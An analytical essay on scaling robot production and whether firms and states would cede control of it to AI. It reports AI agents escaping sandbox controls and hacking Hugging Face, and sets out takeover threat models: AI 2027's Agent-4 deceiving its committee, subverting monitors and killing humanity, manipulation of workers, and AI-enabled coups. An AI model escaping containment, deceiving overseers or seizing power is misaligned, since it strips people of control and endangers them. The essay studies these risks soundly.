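Demand is currently the tightest limit on production. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, and the Liuzhou plant could make that many in 19 or 20 shifts. UBTech's management aims to build and deliver a total of more than 10,000 robots for industrial use over 2026 and 2027, 聯合新聞網 reports. Even that would leave the plant idle most of the time. An AI that controlled the plant's hours could make more robots, but it would need salespeople to find buyers for them.

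The fivefold figure is still a concern because the limits are commercial and would loosen if orders grew or the company's own plants began to take the robots. For now, extra shifts also require extra workers, so a manager has to hire people or persuade existing staff to work nights. This gives people an informal veto over volume, though no one designed it as a safeguard. Each job that moves from people to machines weakens that veto, even if the board gives the software no new authority.

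People can raise production quickly too. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of personal robots, said its cumulative output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in the 14 days after 25 October, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That is about 357 robots a day, compared with 48 from one shift at Liuzhou. Its robots start at 19,999 yuan, so they are a different product from an industrial humanoid. The pace doesn't show whether software or managers set the target, and the head of the business unit credited the company's manufacturing process, quality management and suppliers.

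### Who gets the robots

XPeng plans to try IRON in its industrial parks as well as its own shops. The robots will greet customers, present cars, guide visitors, carry small items and do inspections, Xinhua reports, and the company wants to use the experience to refine its algorithms. The American company Figure, which had built more than 350 of its Figure 03 robots by April 2026, similarly kept some for internal development and collecting data. PrimeBOT began by handing over robots in seven Chinese cities. The companies present these business decisions about customers and data as their own.

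Buyers usually give a delivered robot a narrow task. BMW used Figure's earlier model to place sheet-metal parts for welding at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months, the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Its software determined how the robot moved, but not which car to build or which task to do.

Software enforces limits on some robots. For years the drone maker DJI programmed its aircraft to refuse flights near airports and other sensitive sites unless the user obtained an unlock. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, and said that the operator bears final responsibility. The software had determined whether each flight was allowed, but DJI held the release authority, because it wrote the rule and could remove it.

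More independent robots could shift a little of that authority. XPeng says IRON can run its AI model on its own chips without a remote operator, so nobody has to approve each action in a showroom. UBTech says a Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, so running out of power no longer ends its shift. Owners can still switch these robots off, but they have to notice a reason to do so.

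Leasing would give companies an obvious opportunity to let software decide who receives a robot. Agile Robots envisions customers renting robots for busy seasons. If two warehouses wanted the same 50 machines in December, a booking program might allocate them by price or contract date, much as airlines allocate seats. The company probably wouldn't regard delegating that decision as handing power to an AI.

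### A language model runs a shop

Factory software has narrow tasks, so it provides little evidence about how a general AI would behave with a manager's powers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude some of a manager's powers in Project Vend, a small trial with the testing company Andon Labs. Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The arrangement resembles a robot plant in which an AI has authority over production volume and release while human workers do the physical work.

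Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and bad at making money. Customers talked it into discounts. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. This was delegation, because Anthropic could end the experiment at any time.

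In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop expanded to other cities and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the AI to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This kept it from agreeing to whatever a customer proposed.

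Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper, but this worked less well. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs also supported a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, until a member of staff pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures. Two AI systems built on the same model may share weaknesses, in which case one's approval adds little protection against the other's mistakes. A company that used one copy to run robot production and another to check it should expect some of the same problems.

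The trial is only rough evidence about robot factories. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the shop was unusual because its customers were employees who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. A factory would have contracts and accountants, and fewer people trying to trick it. It would also have much more to lose. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 averaged about 640,000 yuan per robot, so one unnecessary shift at Liuzhou would leave the company with 48 robots without buyers, worth about 31 million yuan.

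## Robots that build robots, and what changes if people are no longer needed

UBTech's plant at Liuzhou uses robots to make robots, but it would soon stop if its suppliers withheld motors and chips. A production system's *closure* is the share of its parts, energy and labour that it can supply itself, and at Liuzhou this share is low. A system with complete closure could keep making robots even if everyone outside it refused to cooperate. People who expect robots to multiply very fast, or who worry that nobody could stop them, usually assume nearly complete closure.

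### From a sea of parts to the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on whether a machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his simplest design. A machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together in order. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its own tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

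Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts that it doesn't have to make. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case, in which a robot finishes another robot just by inserting a fuse. By a loose definition that robot reproduces, although factories elsewhere did nearly all the work of making the new one. The humanoids that carry boxes at Liuzhou reproduce in roughly the same sense.

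In a 1980 summer study for NASA, one team planned a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" factory, which would use lunar minerals as raw material. The team wanted to avoid sending construction workers, who would be expensive to keep there and in constant danger. To reach closure, the point at which the factory could make everything it needed, the team proposed identifying what the factory couldn't make, adding equipment to make it, and repeating the process because the new equipment would have needs of its own.

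The team intended people on Earth to control and reprogram the factory remotely, and those people could also redesign later copies. A production system can therefore have complete closure while people keep authority over its design.

Suppose the 100-ton lunar factory could make 95 per cent of its own mass, so that Earth had to send the other 5 tons for every copy. That is little cargo for the first few copies, but going from one factory to 1,024 takes 1,023 copies and 5,115 tons. If Earth could send only 100 tons a year, the Moon would gain 20 factories a year, however many it already had, and none if the shipments stopped. The missing 5 per cent would probably be the parts that are hardest to make on the Moon, such as computer chips, because the designers would have dealt with the easier parts first.

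Humanoid production on Earth has a similar gap. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that the first component to run out would be the reducer, the precision gear unit between a motor and a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and at six planetary reducers per robot, that is enough for only 500,000 humanoids, even if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that chipmaking does. Until it does, a company that could make every other part would still depend on reducer manufacturers.

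### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar coined the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They describe three stages of this growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them, advises each one in real time and coordinates large projects. The note estimates that output per worker would double as ordinary workers approached the standard of the best, that better-run firms would produce three times as much, and that the manual workforce would double as office workers lost their jobs and joined it. Together these would multiply output by 12, which the note rounds to about 10.

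Each factor is open to dispute, and their product is even more so. Some of the best workers' advantage may come from working at the best firms, in which case multiplying the factors counts it twice. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so moving office workers into manual jobs may not double the manual workforce. And a plant can't produce ten times as much without more machines and materials. Even a smaller gain would still be large, and this stage doesn't require better robots. This stage would give an AI a good deal of process authority while leaving all the physical work to people, who could refuse to do it.

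In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines replace human physical labour, including the labour of making more robots. The factories would reproduce as a group, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because existing equipment suits human workers, but Davidson and Hadshar expect better-adapted shapes to replace them. They also say that people may choose not to automate this far.

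The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small objects are quicker to make, which is one reason bacteria multiply faster than large animals. This stage is the most speculative, and the arguments about power don't depend on it.

### How long a doubling would take

The speed of the second stage is usually given as a doubling time, which is how long the number of robots, or the stock of productive machinery, takes to double. Forethought tentatively estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. Davidson and Hadshar reach this estimate in two ways.

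The first compares what factories are worth with what they make. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints billions, which is a thousand times too small for American manufacturing, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would reproduce its own value in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

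Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. It is too short because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of new capital. But autonomous factories could run day and night, which they think outweighs the labour cost. They also suggest that superhuman management might cut the time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

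The last correction affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. But the calculation also leaves out the fact that new machines would start making machines before the original stock had reproduced itself, which would shorten the time. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is 2.1 years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or roughly 1.4 years, even without superhuman management.

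The second route is to calculate how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Five months is too short, because today's price assumes that the maker can use an existing factory. Robots that doubled in number would soon need new factories, and each factory would have to pay for itself before the next doubling instead of over about ten years. With a two-year doubling time, the factory would add five times as much to the cost of each robot. According to the note, a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in five months, which would cover this, but the correct figure is 4.8 times. The conclusion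 probably still holds, because the factory is only part of a robot's cost. Rushed construction also costs more, and together these corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. The note then halves the estimate, which brings it back to about a year or less, by assuming that half the present cost of a robot pays for human mental work that AI would do almost for free.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note shows signs of haste: a summary table inverts both ratios, and the end of the appendix gives "a few years" for initial doublings, while the main text gives about one year. The note supports a doubling time between a month and a decade, with a year as a reasonable central guess.

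A more careful calculation comes out close to theirs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If there were only one industry, its fastest growth rate g would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k,

where a is the share of output used up as materials, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Suppose a dollar of output uses 50 cents of materials and 7 cents of replacements, and needs 70 cents of capital. The industry can then grow at a rate of about 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. The series solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, using a method that also goes back to von Neumann, and with free labour and today's working hours it happens to get the same 0.61.

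It then adds the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining, a switch away from fossil fuels, and construction delays. The doubling time is 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they would in a wartime emergency, and nine months if they never stop. If people consume some of the output instead of reinvesting it all, these become about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current working hours. The main limit is how fast industry can produce metals, machinery and buildings, so the payback time of a single robot is a poor guide to the doubling time.

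The two estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder for suggesting the comparison of capital with output. Arnscheidt did much of the early work behind the LessWrong series, and Davidson commented on it. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could reproduce themselves. All of them assume full automation, so their agreement is evidence about what would follow from closure, but little evidence about whether anyone will achieve it.

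Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too few of the machines needed. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a general account of the input-output analysis, Binder (2026) calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AGI arrived and another two to double again.

Small differences in doubling time become enormous over a decade. The table starts from one million robots and assumes that each rate stays constant.

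| Doubling time | Robots after ten years |
|---|---:|
| 6 years (the most recent doubling, according to Forethought) | 3.2 million |
| 2.2 years | 23 million |
| 1.2 years | 320 million |
| 1 year | 1.02 billion |
| 9 months | 10.3 billion |

The note gives no source for the six-year doubling time, which may be slightly too short. The International Federation of Robotics' count of industrial robots implies nearly seven years, and about eight for the next doubling. At any of these rates, a board or ministry that reviewed the number of robots once a year would now find around a tenth more each time. If the number doubled every year, it would find twice as many each time, and a decision to stop building that took two years to reach would apply to four times as many robots as when the discussion began.

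Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as factories gain experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, the first three doublings would last three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. These periods add up to six years, by which time there would be infinitely many robots. That is impossible, so the acceleration would have to stop sooner. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the doubling time might bottom out at days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, though an analogy with animals is weak evidence about factories.

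### A sceptic's timetable

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about when full automation will begin. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any people. Lee, a journalist, gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

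Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, brought people lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He also thinks robot hands are far behind human ones and that repair costs may matter even more, since a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because of an elbow motor isn't worth buying.

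Once somebody has a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. If there are 10,000 robots at the start, reaching 100 million in 20 years requires the number to double every 18 months, and reaching a billion in ten years requires it to double every seven months. Lee's growth rates would then be about as fast as those in the LessWrong series, but he disputes how soon there will be a robot worth mass-producing.

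Ordinary companies run by people can also grow this fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable". That would mean doubling every eight or nine months from 2025. They leave out robots that build robots and assume human managers throughout. A few years of rapid growth in humanoid sales would therefore be weak evidence of closure. Growth that continued after factories ran short of workers would be better evidence.

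Cotra replies to Lee that the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, and that AI is improving quickly. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks. But he expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person to do the rest, perhaps for a long time. The new Chinese production lines for humanoid robots are consistent with his view, since people at Foshan reportedly still wire the electronics by hand.

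Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on such work because it pays well, and later systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for chip plants, where one worker's skill is worth a lot of money, than for the thousands of small suppliers further up the chain, which have less reason to record what their staff know.

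### Dependence as a check

If an AI relies on people to repair its robots and supply its chips, those people could stop it by refusing to work, even if no law or contract gave them a right to revoke its authority. They would lose this check if robots could do all of that work themselves.

In the essay that led to the debate with Lee, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would need mines, power plants and chip factories as well as robots. She asks whether AI systems with goals of their own could take over the world, and self-sufficiency matters to that question because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

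Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks tens of millions would also be needed if an AI made all of a society's high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carried them out. The work is scattered, he says, so if a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. He doubts that people would accept this arrangement, and they could block the AI's decisions by refusing to carry them out.

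Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would do little to slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to the twentieth. At one doubling a year, that allows a little over four years of growth. He is probably right about growth, if the workers can learn the job and are willing to move. But throughout that time, the people doing the remaining task in a robot industry with 95 per cent closure could halt production.

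That power depends on how long the robots last. If each robot works for five years and the fleet's ages are evenly spread, four-fifths of the robots would still be running a year after the technicians walked out. If the robots broke down weekly, like the one in Lee's example, the fleet would stop within days. More durable robots or a large store of spare parts would weaken the technicians' power well before closure was complete. The technicians may also have to give in first if robots produce their food and electricity.

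The main objection to relying on this check, which Cotra raises herself, is that an AI could gain power by persuasion, without robots. AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, and might control the world while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always been in that position. A king depends on farmers and road-menders, but none of them can depose him alone, and most keep working even under a government they dislike.

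The objection shows that an AI's dependence on people is no guarantee, but the number of people still matters. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to keep nearly all of them cooperative, and any of them might expose a secret plan. If it needed only a few hundred, bribes or threats might be enough. In the debate, Cotra says a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once the number falls to thousands or hundreds. She would like researchers to map every job that AI systems depend on and track how the total changes.

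Even a robot industry that needed no human workers could be stopped. An army could destroy its power lines, or its owners could send a stop command if the robots obeyed it. But somebody would have to act, perhaps against resistance, whereas today workers can stop production by not turning up.

### When a few people command the robots

A group that seizes a country has always needed soldiers to follow its orders, and enough officials and workers to stay at their posts afterwards. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar, with Lukas Finnveden, warned of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group that controls advanced AI no longer needs this cooperation. If machines do the fighting and the work, soldiers and workers lose most of their power to stop the group by refusing to cooperate.

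Binder applies similar reasoning to governments that already hold power. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this has helped keep them accountable. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. He writes, "Full automation could make every state a petrostate." In his view, a government could gradually lose its reasons to listen to citizens as robots took over one job after another, without anyone plotting it.

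Robots could make a coup easier long before factories could do without people. A coup may succeed or fail within days, so its leaders need command of enough armed robots or drones at the start (release authority, in the terms used here). It matters little at that stage whether those machines can build others. Closure becomes important later, when the new rulers are trying to keep power and have to run the power stations through a strike.

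The number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs could also fall well before closure. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, plus about 40,000 people to build the factories. The estimate excludes suppliers' staff, who would be far more numerous. Still, a government could pay or intimidate 120,000 people much more easily than a whole electorate.

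The comparison with oil has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had elections and independent courts before it had oil. Countries that already have strong institutions when they automate might keep them. But courts rely on officials and soldiers to obey a ruling against a minister, and robots will do that only if somebody has designed them to. Until now a would-be dictator has had to win over those officials and soldiers. If robots replace them, much may depend on a few engineers who write the rules about whose orders the robots follow.

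Those engineers are also an obstacle to a coup. Robots need software updates, and anyone who prepares or approves them could refuse or go to the press. An AI trained to reject unlawful orders might refuse as well. If the AI has aims of its own, the leader may have only formal authority over the robots while the AI actually controls them. A leader who replaces soldiers with robots still depends on the robots and on whoever can change them. This dependence gives some protection, but less if AI systems take over the engineers' work too.

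Coup leaders would also face other people's robots. If ten companies and several ministries each had a fleet, no small group could count on having the largest force. Unequal growth could upset that balance. If one company owned a tenth of a country's robots and doubled its fleet every year, while everyone else's doubled every two years, it would own about 31 per cent after four years and half after a little more than six. Its rivals and the government would have time to notice, but the growth could come from a series of ordinary board decisions to build another factory.

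## Would developers and governments hand over control?

A board that votes to build one more robot factory still holds its volume authority. An AI would get that authority only if the board granted it, or if the board kept the right to decide and stopped using it. The argument that companies and governments will let an AI run robot production has four premises:

1. A general AI would run robot production better than people whom it merely advises.
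2. Companies and states that kept people in every decision would fall behind those that didn't.
3. The people with the right to decide would judge the gain larger than the risk.
4. Nobody who could block the handover would do so.

The four-step argument is a reconstruction, and different authors defend different parts of it. It is easier to test on one power at a time, because a company might accept every step when deciding whether to let the AI set the factory schedule, but still think it too risky to give the AI control of the off switch.

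### A handover in fiction

*AI 2027* is the most detailed account of a handover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published the story in 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, after running about 25 tabletop exercises and collecting comments from more than 100 people. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is a few months behind. The dates are probably its weakest part. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median guesses were later, and they acknowledged that events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

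In October 2027 a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials hears evidence that the company's best model, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to Agent-4. People give one power after another to Agent-5 and later to the AI that replaces it.

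| When | Who makes the grant | What the AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain, with the committee's support | More autonomy over power plants, data centres, new products, lobbying and defence research |
| December 2027 | The US administration | A role as adviser to senior officials and military leaders |
| By mid-2028 | OpenBrain | Control of all the company's computing |
| 2028 | The US military | A wide role in the forces and in arms production, with people out of the loop |
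| 2028 | The US government, with private investors | Central planning of special economic zones, where the government waives red tape |
| 2029 and 2030 | Governments around the world | More zones, then land outside them |

China does much the same with its own AI. Inside the American zones, Agent-5 designs the factories and robots and directs every detail of the workers' tasks through phones and augmented-reality glasses. It uses most of the new capacity to build more. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, about 20 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. UBTech would need 228 plants like the one at Liuzhou, running nonstop, to match that output.

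In the story, the AI gains authority over how many robots are built by becoming the central planner, without anyone explicitly granting it. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system that monitors it, leaving people with only formal authority. A year later most leaders and managers still hold their posts, but only for show. In 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills them.

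A story can show that such a series of grants of control is internally consistent, but not that it is likely. The story has a second ending, in which the committee goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and ends up with a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Its authors think this choice is better than the one in the first ending, but they don't recommend either path.

### Advice or command

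Agent-5 is so far ahead of people that they could hardly run the zones without it. But people can benefit from a superior planner by taking its advice, without giving it the right to decide. The chief engineer in the earlier example already approved most of what the AI recommended, so letting the AI decide would hardly have changed which robot hands the company made. The company would also have lost any unrecorded knowledge she had of customers and suppliers.

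Agents that work alone for a long time still need people to tell them what to make. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't defined what it counted as human intervention. They still took the project as further evidence that agents can work nearly alone on certain tasks for very long periods. The equivalent in a robot factory would be a long specification from the board, which would let the AI choose its methods but tightly limit its aims.

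Giving an AI control works better than having it advise people when decisions are fast and numerous. Nobody at Liuzhou could approve 96,000 screws in a shift. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expected the owner of a superintelligence to buy car factories, or go into partnership with them, and convert them to make robots. The AI could then direct unskilled building workers, as in the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion, and a foreman who had to approve every instruction would hold up the whole site.

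It is hard to say how much an AI in charge would speed up production, because people have sometimes done it very quickly themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, cites the bomber plant at Willow Run. The American government asked Ford to build it during the Second World War, and three years later the plant was finishing a bomber every hour. In the scenario, a superintelligence makes a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander says he is sceptical of that. He attributes Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. An AI would have to get most of these from people, and superior planning doesn't replace them.

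### What caution costs

Suppose an AI takes a day to redesign a robot's hand, tooling and tests take eight weeks, and managers take two weeks to approve the result. The approval cuts the number of redesigns from 6.4 a year to 5.1, or by about a fifth. If better machines shortened tooling and tests to one week, the same approval would cut the number from 46 a year to 17, or by nearly two-thirds. Human approval therefore reduces output proportionally more when the other steps are fast, and in today's robot industry most of them are slow.

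Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this argument. In a 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish improvements in AI models from the later stages, in which companies build products on the models, users learn those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving itself. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

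Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged buildings and work around many small motors. Likewise, a robot maker that gave an AI full authority tomorrow would still have to wait for Jiangsu Leili to make its finger motors, and a more cautious competitor would be waiting for the same supplier.

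Slow adoption so far doesn't guarantee slow adoption later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI will behave like earlier technologies. The special economic zones in the scenario would also avoid some of these limits, since a new plant in a desert has no old layout or workforce to reorganise and, by government order, few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that creating such zones is a political choice. They describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction, which makes it hard to refute and a little less useful as a forecast.

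States have a stronger reason than companies to fear falling behind. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines that full automation brings annual growth of 50 per cent and half-hearted automation 25 per cent. If China were also approaching superintelligence, he writes, a delay of more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide" for the United States. But if two equal economies grew at those rates, the faster one would be only 20 per cent larger after one year and would need nearly four years to become twice the size of the other. A cautious government would therefore have some time to see whether its rival's AI stayed under control.

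Weapons could matter before total output does. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that each side would fear the other's robots and weapons, which might win wars or even undo nuclear deterrence. He expects leaders on both sides to want an agreement but to distrust each other too much to rely on one. A small lead in the right weapon might decide a war between countries with economies of the same size, so the growth figures understate the pressure on governments.

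The premise looks weaker, though, if a company keeps people in only some decisions. If a factory takes 18 months to build, a six-week board review adds about 8 per cent to the time. A company could automate its scheduling completely, keep the board's vote on new factories and lose very little to a rival that had automated both.

### Gains, risks and who bears them

The leaders of AI companies speak openly about very large gains. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers what would happen if people made the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way and those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mines and trucks to factories. They would build more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres, and progress would then "obviously be quite different", he writes. At the 2026 rate of production, the first million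 would take about 20 years.

Altman describes what robots could do, but he doesn't say who would decide how many to build, or propose that an AI should. In his plan, developers would first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as reliably getting AI systems to act towards what people really want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without concentrating it in one person, company or country. The essay supports the premise that leaders would judge the gain larger than the risk, but only if the alignment problem is solved, and nobody has solved it yet.

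How AI companies use AI in their own research is better evidence of whether they would hand over control than what they write about robots. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervise this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. An AI can apparently do most of the work on a product while people still direct most of it, but the share that it directs can grow quickly.

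This is the closest real precedent for giving a general AI design authority over robots. Managers who knew the risks better than almost anyone decided that the speed justified them. They did so less than a year after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, although the guide's argument doesn't depend on that claim. But research is easier to delegate than a robot factory. A software developer can discard a failed experiment and doesn't have to wait for a gear supplier to open a new production line.

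The best evidence on the other side is an incident from July 2026, when several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

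OpenAI then held back several things that it wanted:

- In August it said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th.
- In September another agent got round internet restrictions during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, until it was confident of additional safeguards.
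- Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic, which had disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These decisions count against any simple version of the premise. OpenAI gave up training time and a major product launch while its competitors kept working. It also let three outside researchers examine the attack for six days, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that the company had no legal duty to publish so much detail. The committee in *AI 2027* kept its suspect model running, but it had only circumstantial evidence, whereas OpenAI had an actual break-in. However, the August pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI then restarted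 the largest run. It seems to have decided that, with better safeguards, the gain again outweighed the risk.

Altman was also still enthusiastic days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack. He said in an interview that the singularity had arrived and would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in the same article, considered the attack less momentous. He said that the models were carrying out a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

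Jackson is right on both points, but neither is very reassuring about robot production. An AI ordered to meet a production target could also overstep its limits, such as by breaking into a supplier's ordering system to move its own order up the queue. And while OpenAI could stop a test at little expense, a manufacturer might lose a year's revenue by stopping an AI that ran all its plants. The attack also weakens the claim in AI as Normal Technology that controlling AI systems with the wrong aims is possible and doesn't even seem particularly hard. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and failed, although it was running them with reduced safeguards.

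Leaders who estimate the risk correctly may still accept more of it than everyone else would. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by handing production to an AI if nothing went wrong, but a disaster would wipe out the company's own value of $50 billion and do $5 trillion of damage to other people. If the company counts only its own gains and losses, it goes ahead whenever the chance of disaster is below one in six, but if it had to pay for all the damage, it would go ahead only below about one in 500. Personal ambition can lead leaders to accept even more risk. The summary of AI 2027 points out that the people who decide whether to slow down would lose a lot of power by doing so.

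It therefore seems plausible that some leaders would hand over some powers, even where the risk is too great. This is least plausible in the months after a widely publicized accident.

### Who would refuse

The scenario's plot suggests that refusal was possible, although it failed. The safety team asks the committee to shelve Agent-4, someone leaks the team's memo to a newspaper, Congress sends subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. China later offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, and most of the American public favours talks. None of this stops OpenBrain, but the committee's vote is six to four, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. The company's employees also have some power, because their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive.

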